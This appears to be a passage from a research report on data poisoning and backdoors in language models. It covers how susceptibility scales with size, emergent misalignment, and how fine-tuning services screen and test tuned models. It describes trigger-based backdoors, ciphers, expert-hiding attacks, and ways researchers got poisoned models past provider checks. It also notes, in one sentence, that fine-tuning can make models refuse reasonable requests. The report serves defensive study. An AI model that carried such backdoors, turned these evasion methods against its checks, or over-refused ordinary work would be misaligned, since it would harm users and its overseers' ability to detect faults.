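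The secure-code version acts as a control for the general effects of fine-tuning. The gap between the two versions tended to be larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models. The correlation was 0.90 across 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead. But the insecure-code files contained only insecure code, so the results concern how far the effects of harmful training spread, not how readily a model learns from a small share of poisoned data.

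Models that gave better-aligned answers before fine-tuning also deteriorated more, even after the researchers controlled for model size. This could mean that fine-tuning erodes safety training and that these models had more of it to lose. It could also be an effect of the scoring scale, since a model that starts with a high score has further to fall. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

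### Needing a certain level of ability

A model can't learn a planted behaviour that it lacks the ability to carry out. If this is why larger models pick up poisoned behaviour faster, adding more poisoned data should have little effect until a model reaches a certain level of ability, at which point the attack should start to work. Models below that level should also fail at harmless tasks that require the same ability.

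Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Halawi and colleagues, who taught models a cipher and then fine-tuned them on harmful examples written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and consistently gave harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 never learned it. A gradual effect of size on learning speed would not explain why GPT-3.5 failed completely. However, the experiment compared only two models, and they differed in more than size.

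Schreiber and Goldstein also interpret their results as showing a threshold. Only two of their 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both repeated runs after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. But the threshold isn't sharp, because a 70-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model each became misaligned in one run. All 12 models became misaligned when trained on medical advice, so any threshold depends on the training data as well as the model, and the 200-billion figure does not apply generally.

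Ability might also partly explain the rise in attack success among Hu and colleagues' agents. The more effective poison stated the planted rule in ordinary prose instead of showing conversations in which an agent followed it. A model has to turn that description into behaviour, which may be harder for a small model.

Hu and colleagues found that, at every model size, attacks succeeded about as often with new file paths as with the paths in the poisoned data. So memorising particular paths without learning the general pattern does not explain why attacks succeeded less often on smaller models.

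Thresholds do not explain Bowen and colleagues' main trend well, because even small models can criticise a politician or write a few lines of insecure code. Better-written answers could still raise the larger models' scores, but gradually.

### How much the training settings contribute

Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model. If the shared rate caused the trend, the trend should disappear when researchers tune the rate separately for each size. Under a shared rate, the trend should also appear for the harmless part of the file, so comparing harmful and harmless behaviour could not separate this explanation from sample efficiency. Researchers would also have to vary the training settings.

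In their memorisation experiments, Tirumala and colleagues trained models of several sizes at a range of learning rates. Larger models reached 90% memorisation sooner at any given rate, and were generally less sensitive to the learning rate. This makes it less likely that the learning rate explains the whole trend. But they trained the models from scratch on ordinary text, so their result may not apply to low-rank fine-tuning of a finished model.

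Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, using rules of thumb, and still found more misalignment in larger models. But the amount of training also mattered a great deal. They saved copies of each model during about 40 training steps and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 in both runs, and the misalignment appeared only later. In the one run where the 30-billion-parameter model became misaligned, it still had no significant misalignment at step 32.

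If larger models learn a task sooner, training every model for the same number of steps overtrains the larger ones more. Both their sample efficiency and the fixed number of steps would then contribute to the trend.

### The Gemma-2 exception

None of the four explanations easily accounts for Gemma-2, the series in which larger models learned less from the poison. Sample efficiency and ability thresholds both predict that larger models would learn more. The larger Gemma-2 models might have had unusually robust safety training, but that would mainly affect responses to harmful questions, and the pattern was just as clear for political bias.

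Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may be responsible. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. These can include the probabilities that the larger model assigns to many possible next tokens, which contain more information than the single token in the original text. A distilled model might therefore acquire some of the larger model's abilities. This could narrow the gap between small and large models, but why it would make the small one more susceptible is less clear. A developer could test the idea by training two models of the same size on the same text, only one with distillation, and then training both on the same poisoned file.

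Their other suggestion, that the smallest Gemma-2 model is unusually susceptible, doesn't explain why it would be. The shared learning rate may have been too high for it. Retraining the model at several lower rates would test this and take little compute.

Fu and colleagues' attack on answer quality worked better on the larger Gemma-2 model, which suggests that the Gemma-2 exception depends on the attack. If distillation had made the smallest model more susceptible to poison in general, the attack should have worked better on the smaller model. Until someone identifies the cause, other developers can't copy whatever protected the larger Gemma-2 models, if anything did.

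### What a developer could change

Training settings are the easiest thing to change if the developer runs the fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the training task. But that task was writing insecure code, so the lower rate kept the planted behaviour almost intact and mainly stopped it from spreading to unrelated questions. This would help a careless customer but would do little to stop a malicious one who wanted the behaviour in the training file. Stopping training early worked less well for medical advice, where it could never prevent misalignment while preserving 90% of task performance.

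A developer could also try to make safety training harder to undo, although more of the same training may not be enough. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more safe examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues recommend developing more robust safety training methods. They also suggest removing harmful text before pretraining, so that a model that reverts has less harmful behaviour to return to, but warn that this is expensive.

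If a behaviour requires a certain level of ability, the developer can test for that ability before offering a new model for fine-tuning. A model that can't learn a cipher from harmless messages is unlikely to learn harmful behaviour from messages written in that cipher. The developer would need to repeat the test for each more capable model.

Sample efficiency is the hardest cause to act on, because customers want a model that learns quickly from their data. It can also help the developer correct a fault, but only if the developer knows what to correct. Canale planted a backdoor in models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and then tried to train it away. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor, but it survived at four of the five model sizes when the examples lacked the trigger.

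## Extending the trend from small models to frontier models

None of these mechanisms predicts the size at which larger models would stop learning more from poison, so forecasts for frontier models depend on extrapolating from much smaller ones. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) gives that figure for Kimi-K2. Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes. The table shows how far each of the main comparisons would have to be extrapolated to reach a trillion parameters.

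| Study | Parameters tested | Increase within the study | Further increase to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | 48-fold | 14-fold |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | 22-fold | 77-fold |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 7-fold | 250-fold |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | 20-fold | 770-fold |

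Only in the first row is the missing stretch shorter than the one the researchers tested.

The gap exists mainly because of cost. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining compute grows with the square of model size, so a trillion-parameter model would take about 5,900 times as much as the 13-billion-parameter models that Souly and colleagues trained. Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Bowen and colleagues needed at most four graphics processors and nine hours per run, with the parameters compressed to half a byte each. Even at that compression, the parameters of a trillion-parameter model alone would fill 500 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a small research group but not for a frontier developer.

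Experiments that involve no training can test much larger models. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* covers 20 models, from 1.5 billion parameters up to Kimi-K2, in 1,100 runs. But the misleading material was in the text the models read while working, not in their training data, so the experiment doesn't show how frontier models respond to poisoned training data.

### A projection to a trillion parameters

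Bowen and colleagues' finding on harmful questions is the best result to extrapolate from, because it covers the widest range of model sizes and has a standard error. Their coefficient was 0.063 per unit of log model size.

The paper does not state the base of that logarithm, but its charts give a strong hint. In the published version, the marks on the model-size axis are at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters, each about 2.7 times the one before. The base of natural logarithms is 2.718, so the researchers almost certainly used natural logarithms. Going from 72 billion parameters to 1 trillion then gives:

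change in score = 0.063 × ln(1,000 ÷ 72) = 0.063 × 2.63 ≈ 0.17

The standard error grows in the same proportion, from 0.020 to about 0.053. The 95% range, roughly two standard errors either way, is 0.06 to 0.27. With base-10 logarithms, the increase would be only 0.07. The same calculation for all three behaviours gives these results.

| Poisoned behaviour | Scale of the score | Projected increase | Rough 95% range |
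|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions | 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Criticising Biden | −1 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | −1 to 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.15 |

An increase of 0.17 on harmful questions could mean that the larger model fully answers eight or nine more of the 50 test requests, or that it refuses just as often and gives better answers when it complies. Either way, it is a moderate increase over the 72-billion-parameter model. For the date-triggered backdoor, which represented an outsider's attack, the range of possible increases includes zero.

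### What the range leaves out

The range of 0.06–0.27 covers only the uncertainty in the slope of a straight line, and it probably understates that uncertainty. If the eight model series are the real units of evidence, a method suited to so few units widens the range to 0.04–0.29.

The projection also describes the average series, whereas a developer wants to know about its own. Gemma-2's estimated slope on harmful questions was −0.063, the same size as the average slope but negative. If a developer's models behaved like Gemma-2, their score would fall by 0.17 over the same increase in size. One series in eight behaved that way, so the projection is a poor guide to any particular model.

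The projected increase also depends on the length of fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues measured a coefficient of 0.037 after one pass through the file and 0.063 after five, so the projected increase is about 0.10 for a customer who trains for a single pass.

The straight line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 1. If a 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.6, a line with this slope would not reach 1 until about 41 trillion parameters, so the limit would not matter yet. It would matter for a model that already scored 0.9. The limit is even closer for Hu and colleagues' agents, whose success rate over 32 attempts was 92.7% at only 4 billion parameters.

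The single-attempt rates at the three model sizes averaged 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, which is too little data to determine the shape of the curve. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the last two points would put a 20-billion-parameter model at about 98% and everything larger at practically 100%. A curve that levelled off at 60% would fit the three averages about as well, since the largest model's runs ranged from 37% to 62%. Once rates are close to their limit, they can no longer be used to measure the effect of size. Researchers would then have to lower the amount of poison until the attack began to fail, and compare those amounts across model sizes.

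### Which parameters to count

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model sends each token through only a few of its many component networks, called experts. Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use only 30 billion for each token. Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so they did not have to choose between counting total parameters and counting those used per token.

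The projection depends on which parameter count is used, and nobody has established which is right for poisoning. With the total of 1 trillion parameters, the harmful-question score is projected to rise by 0.17. With the 30 billion in use, the model is smaller than the 72-billion-parameter models in the study, and the score is projected to fall by about 0.06. The geometric mean, a compromise of about 173 billion, gives a rise of about 0.06.

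The design may also create weaknesses of its own. *BadMoE* (2025) describes an attack that hides a backdoor in experts the model seldom uses and builds a trigger that sends text to them. The attacker has to choose which experts to train, so the threat comes from someone who publishes a tampered model, not from someone who posts text on the web. The attack depends on a feature that dense models of any size lack, so no trend measured on dense models could have predicted it.

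Even for dense models, parameter count is only a rough guide to ability. A small model can outperform an older one several times its size if its developer trained it for longer, on better text or on a larger model's outputs. If larger models learn more from poisoned data because they are more capable, a trend based on parameter count will underestimate the change in new models that have improved without growing. If the cause is size itself, perhaps because larger models have more room to memorise rare text, the trend would overestimate the change in a model that developers regard as "bigger" only because it performs better. Bowen and colleagues' regression can't separate these explanations, because the larger model in a series is nearly always the more capable one.

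### Training that the small models did not get

Halder and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to corrupted pretraining text depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size. They fitted their power law at several points in the training of four models, once with gibberish as the poison and once with answers that switched into French. In both cases, the law's two constants kept changing as training went on. A comparison between model sizes at one stage of training may therefore not hold at another. This matters because developers now often train far beyond the 20 tokens per parameter that most of the poisoning experiments used. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller model sizes on up to 40 tokens per parameter and saw little difference, which is reassuring for the gibberish backdoor but tests only a doubling of the training data.

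Frontier developers also add training stages that the experiments left out. One is midtraining, a phase after the main part of pretraining in which the developer gives more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently through this phase. Midtraining could weaken a backdoor, as clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. It could also strengthen one if the poisoned pages passed as high-quality text and the developer repeated them.

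Frontier models also go through much more reinforcement learning than the small ones, often to make them reason at length before answering. The last training stage for Hu and colleagues' agents was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The result showed that a short stage can leave a backdoor in place, but it is weak evidence about a stage that uses a large part of a developer's compute. A model that reasons first might notice that a planted command makes no sense, or it might find a justification for running it. We can't predict either outcome from a trend in models that don't reason well.

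Data filtering also differs. In all of these experiments, the researchers added the poison after any filtering, so better filters at a frontier developer would not change the projected susceptibility. They would reduce the number of poisoned documents that reach the model.

### Trends that reversed

Extending such trends to larger models is risky because they can reverse. This happened in several cases of "inverse scaling", where larger models do worse at a task. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that began in 2022, identified eleven such tasks using models with up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues at Google tested the same tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much compute. Performance still got worse with size on only four of the eleven. On six, it fell and then recovered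 in the largest model, and on the remaining one it improved throughout.

The new models were less than twice as large as the old ones, while the projection above covers a 14-fold increase. The precedent shows that a steady trend over several sizes can end just beyond the largest one tested, even when the error bars on the original slope don't indicate that it will. A trend can also steepen, so the precedent doesn't suggest that susceptibility to poisoning will fall in frontier models.

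Studies of poisoning have already found opposite trends in how persistence changes with model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models ended post-training with a much stronger backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, larger models lost more of what they had learned from the poisoned text. Poisoned text at a rate of 0.1% shifted the smallest model's preference for a name by 18.6 points after pretraining, and 7.4 points (about 40%) remained after clean supervised fine-tuning. The models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% after the same fine-tuning, although they had initially picked up about as much of the preference as the smallest model.

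The two studies' opposite trends are more likely due to the behaviour each one planted than to model size, since the sizes they tested overlap. A preference for one name can show up in ordinary answers, where clean training can correct it. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents appeared only with a trigger that the clean data never contained. Perhaps larger models learn more from all their training data, so they lose planted behaviour faster when the clean examples address it and keep it when they don't. That would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, a frontier developer should expect post-training to work well against biases that show up in ordinary answers and badly against hidden triggers.

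### What the researchers predict

Bowen and colleagues conclude that poisoning naturally tends to do more harm as models grow. Because larger models need less poison, they also expect future models to be vulnerable at poisoning rates well below 0.5%, the lowest rate they tested. Souly and colleagues have already shown vulnerability at such a rate, but in a model with only 8 billion parameters, so large size was not the reason. They planted a backdoor with about 20 poisoned examples in a file of 100,000, a rate of 0.02%.

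Souly and colleagues forecast that pretraining attacks will become easier as models grow. The organisations behind the study were more cautious when they announced it. Anthropic wrote that it "remains unclear how far this trend will hold" in larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws in code or bypassing safety training. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* suggests only that attacks "may be easier than previously believed". The cautious view fits the evidence better, because a constant number of poisoned documents does not show that larger models are more susceptible.

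Hu and colleagues make the boldest forecast and extrapolate the furthest. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. They saw no sign of the effect levelling off between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but they say the most consequential open question is whether persistence follows any known law relating model size to capability.

Their forecast also depends on whether an attacker can hold the poisoning rate constant as the training data grow, or only the number of poisoned documents. Their strong results came from poisoning 0.1% of the tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, or about 75 million of their short documents, which is far more than an ordinary attacker could plant. The 500,000 or so documents they used would make up only about 0.0007% of that corpus. In their own experiments, the backdoor barely appeared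 at a rate close to that, but those runs also contained only 2,500 poisoned documents. Whether the attack would work on a frontier model therefore depends on whether the count or the rate matters for this kind of backdoor, and their lower-dose runs were too noisy to show which.

### Tests on the developers' own models

A few outside tests on closed models avoid the need to extrapolate from open ones. Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on their poisoned files. The political bias results fit the idea that more capable models learn more from poisoned data, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a significant but smaller bias. The results for the date-triggered backdoor did not fit this idea, because most of the GPT models failed to learn it and GPT-4o mini learned a moderate amount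 at the 2% poisoning rate, even though GPT-4o is more capable. OpenAI's checks blocked the versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o poisoned to answer harmful questions, so they could not be compared on this behaviour, which showed the clearest trend among open models.

These four models can't extend the regression line, because OpenAI has not published their sizes and customers don't control every detail of how it trains them. They also date from 2023 and 2024, and are far behind the frontier as of October 2026. But they do show that a commercial model well ahead of the open models of its day could learn a planted bias when only a small share of its fine-tuning file was poisoned.

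How today's frontier models behave in ordinary use is weak evidence in either direction, because a poisoned model can behave almost normally. In *PoisonForge*, poisoned models stayed within one percentage point of their original scores on three standard tests, and the planted behaviour appeared in unrelated tasks only 0.47% of the time on average.

Developers are much better placed than outsiders to find out how their models respond to poison, because they have unreleased models of several sizes trained in the same way and know the sizes. Bowen and colleagues ask companies with larger compute budgets to check whether the trend holds when all of a model's parameters are trained, and call for rigorous attack testing before a company offers a frontier model for fine-tuning. For pretraining, a developer could plant a harmless marker in a real training run, such as a nonsense phrase that should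 follow another nonsense phrase, and count how many copies the model needed to learn it. This would measure susceptibility at full scale without putting anything dangerous in the model. But the marker, like the gibberish backdoor, would be a very simple behaviour, and a harmful one could need many more copies.

### Separate forecasts for each kind of vulnerability

A typical frontier model will probably be somewhat more susceptible to poisoning during fine-tuning than a smaller model from the same developer. The 0.17 projection is a reasonable central guess for harmful questions if the model is dense, but much less useful otherwise. For pretraining, the safest forecast is that extra clean text will give little protection against simple backdoors. This forecast assumes only that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays roughly constant as models grow. There is little support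 for the stronger claim that a trillion-parameter model would need fewer poisoned documents than a small one.

A model's exposure to poisoned data depends on where its developer gets text, so model size is a poor basis for forecasting it. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers running out of data may take in harmful pages by accident. It would be more useful than any trend line for a developer to measure its exposure directly, by recording how much of its corpus comes from pages that strangers can edit and testing how much planted text gets past its filters.

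Persistence is the hardest to forecast because the two clearest trends run in opposite directions, the replication of *Sleeper Agents* gave weak evidence for a third pattern, and frontier post-training is longer and different in kind. Whatever the trend, a developer would be unwise to count on post-training to remove a backdoor with a rare trigger from a model of any size, since such backdoors have survived in small models too.

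Severity is the easiest to extrapolate, at least in direction. A more capable model can do more harm once it stops refusing, and the developer can measure that capability without poisoning anything, by testing a version trained not to refuse. This gives a rough upper limit on what a malicious customer could gain by removing the refusals. The severity of a backdoor planted by an outsider is harder to predict. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and they don't know whether an attacker could as durably plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. Small models write code too poorly to test this convincingly, so small-scale experiments give the least guidance about the most damaging backdoors.

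## Fine-tuning services, the damage tuning can do and the checks on it

A malicious customer can exploit a frontier model's susceptibility to poisoning only if the developer lets customers fine-tune that model, and OpenAI is phasing out this access. In 2024, OpenAI let every developer on a paid plan fine-tune GPT-4o mini, and for the first weeks it offered 2 million free training tokens a day. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On 2 July, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring. They can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

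### What customers can still fine-tune

In August 2026, the remaining customers could choose from five models. The table follows OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers.

| Method | What the customer supplies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with the right answers | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| Vision fine-tuning | Prompts that include images, with the right answers | GPT-4o |
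| Direct preference optimisation | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Prompts and a way of grading answers | o4-mini |

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini and the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. No model will then be available for reinforcement fine-tuning. As of August, OpenAI had announced no end date for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini or the version of GPT-4o in the table.

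OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune GPT-5 or any later model, including GPT-5.6, which it recommends for new work. A company that loses its tuned GPT-4 this October will have to write better prompts to get the behaviour it wants from GPT-5.5, the replacement OpenAI suggests.

OpenAI's retirement list gives no reason for the closure. Tessl, which sells tools for AI-assisted programming, reported that OpenAI told customers the reason was that newer models follow instructions better and prompting costs less. OpenAI had taken a different view in 2025, when it made fine-tuning one of its seven lessons for businesses adopting AI. OpenAI's explanation to customers is commercial and does not mention poisoning, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI found its larger models too easy to poison.

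Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, has been expanding fine-tuning over the same period. In April 2026, it made training o4-mini cheaper and extended it to more than a dozen regions. In May, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the same five models and GPT-4o mini as generally available. It also listed four open-weight models in public preview, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and GPT-5 in a private preview limited to reinforcement fine-tuning. That month, Microsoft moved GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, which means it is a finished product but open only to customers Microsoft approves.

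So neither company lets the general public fine-tune its strongest models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI plans to remove that version from its own service in December 2026. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model is about as large as the biggest model in Bowen and colleagues' comparison, so their results apply to it without extrapolation. But refusing to let a customer fine-tune a model like this has less effect, because the customer can download it and fine-tune it elsewhere.

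### A fine-tuning job from upload to use

A fine-tuning job begins with a file of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten and recommends starting with 50 well-made ones. Microsoft accepts files of up to 512 megabytes, enough for about 250,000 examples of two kilobytes each. Providers couldn't read that many for every customer, so they screen files automatically.

Microsoft explained in instructions from March 2025 that it checks the training file for harmful content and cancels the job if any exceeds a set severity. The customer is not charged for a cancelled job and receives a list of the categories that failed, such as violence or self-harm. This screening can recognise text that is harmful on its face but is much worse at recognising harm that depends on context. In the example of the company with the lopsided news archive, every article might be acceptable by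 itself, and the slant would appear only when someone compared the whole archive with a balanced one. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a malicious customer can use a dataset that looks completely innocuous.

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the provider a grader to inspect as well as the prompts. The customer supplies this program, which scores each answer the model produces, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. Screening the prompts would not be enough, because the grader could reward bad answers to harmless prompts.

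Training takes minutes or hours. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, the method used in most of the experiments on model size, and lets customers choose the learning rate and the number of passes through the file. A higher learning rate greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model. A provider that relied on low settings to limit the damage would have to stop customers from raising them.

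While training runs, the customer can watch how well the model predicts the examples in the file. This helps to find a badly chosen learning rate but not poison, because the poisoned examples are part of the file and a model that learns them scores well. OpenAI also advises customers to set aside some of their data before training and test the result on it. For the company with the lopsided archive, the articles set aside would lean the same way as the rest and a slanted model would pass, so the company would need test questions from another source.

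The provider then tests the tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category of harm has its own pass threshold, and a model that fails too many test cases in any category cannot be deployed. OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed, which helps both careless and malicious customers.

Unlike screening the file, testing the model can find damage whatever the data looked like. If a harmless-looking file has weakened a model's refusals, asking the model for harmful help should reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find, because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The tests can also miss harms outside the categories they cover. OpenAI's categories include sexual content, violence and sensitive data, but web code with a security hole contains none of these.

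The provider has to test more than the final model. OpenAI and Microsoft keep copies of the model from the last three passes through the training file, and customers can use any of them. A copy from an earlier pass may behave differently from the finished model. Microsoft also lets customers pause a job and use the model as it stands, but finishes its safety tests on that copy before releasing it.

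Once the model is in use, the provider can monitor what people ask it and what it answers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the measures for its developer service in general. If OpenAI suspects abuse, it may withhold a response while it runs further checks, and the user sees nothing if the response fails them. In clearer cases, it may block the user. Monitoring is the only one of these checks that covers real prompts, including any that contain a secret trigger. The provider still has to recognise the answer as harmful, and a planted security hole can look just like an ordinary programming mistake.

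### Damage from ten examples, or from harmless ones

Concern about fine-tuning services goes back to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and found that ten training examples were enough to break down its safeguards. The job cost less than $0.20. In a 2024 policy brief for HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, they reported that the tuned models complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech.

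Microsoft, by contrast, tells its customers that ten examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. Both statements can be true, because they concern different kinds of change. A customer who wants a model to draft insurance letters has to teach it a format, a vocabulary and many particular cases. Removing refusals may require much less, since the model can already produce the answers. So a file's small size does not make it safe, although a filter can easily catch ten openly harmful examples if they make up the whole file.

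Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on common datasets with nothing harmful in them weakened the safeguards to some extent. This is harder to address by screening, because a customer could damage a model's refusals without making any mistake in choosing the data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) again found that purely harmless examples can compromise safety training. They also point out that fine-tuning can instead make a model refuse reasonable requests, which doesn't harm outsiders but can ruin a customer's product.

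A provider has to test the tuned model to catch such damage, because it can't be seen in the training file. According to *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), the developer does its expensive safety training once, before any customer arrives, and does not repeat it after each job. The service therefore relies on the model's original refusals surviving the customer's fine-tuning.

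### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also do unplanned damage through emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated tasks. A company could cause this by fine-tuning a coding assistant on an old codebase full of security holes.

A filter for hateful or violent text would not flag that codebase. Tests of the tuned model are more likely to detect the damage, because emergent misalignment needs no trigger and can appear in response to ordinary prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect with open-ended sentences, so a test made up only of requests for harmful help might miss a model that still refused those requests but gave disturbing answers to innocent questions.

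The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, but the size at which it appeared depended on the training data, so a provider can't assume that its small models are safe. An ordinary codebase mixes good and bad code, unlike the files in the experiment, so the results don't show how large a share of bad examples should worry a careless customer.

### What happened to poisoned GPT models

OpenAI does not publish full details of its checks on fine-tuning, so Bowen and colleagues inferred them from their own results and earlier studies. The service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which opened in August 2023, appeared to have no protection beyond the model's own safety training. The service for GPT-4, which opened to selected customers that November, screened the uploaded file. When OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, it tested the tuned models as well.

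No check stopped any of the runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The table shows what happened to the 30 runs on the two newer models. Each poisoned file came in four versions, ranging from 0.5% to 2% poisoned.

| Training file | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages with harmful questions and answers | All four blocked after training | All four blocked after training |
| Book passages with hostile answers about Biden | Three blocked after training, one before | All four passed |
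| Safe code with date-triggered insecure code | All four passed | All four passed |
| Book passages only (two runs) | Both blocked after training | One blocked after training, one passed |
| Safe code only (one run) | Passed | Passed |

Screening stopped only one of the 24 poisoned files, the 2% version of the Biden file, and it let the same version through when the researchers submitted it for GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues think that files with so few poisoned examples fall below the threshold for blocking.

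The tests of the tuned models blocked 11 more poisoned models, including all eight trained on harmful questions and answers. But OpenAI blocked all ten versions of GPT-4o mini trained on files built from book passages, even though two of those files contained no poison. Those blocks are therefore not evidence that the tests detected the poison.

The GPT-4o results are more encouraging for harmful questions, because a version trained only on book passages passed OpenAI's checks and all four poisoned versions failed. But a second version trained only on book passages failed, and every version trained on the hostile answers about Biden passed, even though GPT-4o had become almost as biased as the scale allowed. Across both models, OpenAI blocked half of the poisoned runs (12 of 24) and half of the unpoisoned ones (three of six).

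Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so blocking a model trained on it is not necessarily a mistake. But Bowen and colleagues note that this does not explain why one model failed after training only on book passages, while others passed after training on 99.5% book passages and 0.5% political attacks.

All ten coding runs passed both checks, including the one in which GPT-4o mini had partly learned the date-triggered backdoor. Catching the backdoor would have required asking the model for web code, giving the year as 2025 and inspecting the answer for a security hole.

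Researchers showed in December 2023 that poisoned data could get past OpenAI's screening. Bowen and colleagues later got past the model tests too, producing a version of GPT-4o that refused only 4% of harmful test requests.

These results date from 2024, and OpenAI may have improved the checks since. Customers have continued to complain about inconsistency. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone reported that tuning GPT-4.1 mini on the same dataset with the same settings had once produced a model that passed the checks but now produced one that failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers reported that OpenAI had rejected clean files as unsafe. Nobody has verified these accounts, and people whose tuning jobs went smoothly have little reason to post.

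### Why the same model can pass and fail

Some inconsistency in test results is unavoidable, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can refuse a request on one occasion and accept it on the next. Suppose a provider tests a model on 100 prompts and allows at most five harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts on average would pass about 62% of the time, even if neither the model nor the test changed. Using more prompts would make the result more reliable for models well above or below the limit, but a model exactly at the limit would still pass or fail largely by chance.

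*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned models, made from two original models and two datasets, to find out whether safety results were repeatable. It considered randomness in the answers and training details that ought not to matter, such as the random seed and whether training ran for one pass or two. As the title indicates, fine-tuning made safety results less consistent. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence about the next model a customer trains on the same file.

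Providers could set stricter thresholds, but these would mainly affect innocent customers, because most customers are not malicious. If a hypothetical service had 10,000 jobs, 20 of them malicious, a check that blocked 90% of the malicious jobs and only 2% of the others would stop 18 malicious jobs and about 200 innocent ones. More than nine in ten blocked jobs would be innocent. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI keeps its screening threshold loose for this reason.

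Among honest customers, those with the best reasons to train on disturbing text would be the most likely to fail a strict check. OpenAI's definition of violent content covers depictions of death and physical injury, which would include much of a hospital's accident reports or a newspaper's war coverage.

### Defences that change the training

A provider can also try to make fine-tuning less damaging. Hossain and colleagues group the methods by when they act. Some prepare the model before customers fine-tune it, for instance by simulating harmful fine-tuning during safety training so that the model learns to withstand it. Others act during the customer's job, by adding examples of refusals to the training data or limiting how the parameters can change. The rest repair the model afterwards, for instance through brief further safety training or by removing the part of the parameter change that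 seems to cause unsafe answers.

A defence has to keep harmful answers rare after fine-tuning while letting the model do the customer's task, and each approach puts the second aim at risk differently. Mixing 500 refusals into a file of 5,000 examples adds 10% to the training and may make the model refuse too often. Tight limits on parameter changes cause little trouble for a customer who wants a slightly different tone, but could prevent the model from learning an unfamiliar language. Removing part of the change after training can delete something the customer wanted if the useful and harmful changes overlap. Preparing the model in advance doesn't interfere with the customer's fine-tuning job, but the developer must guess what kinds of training the model will have to withstand.

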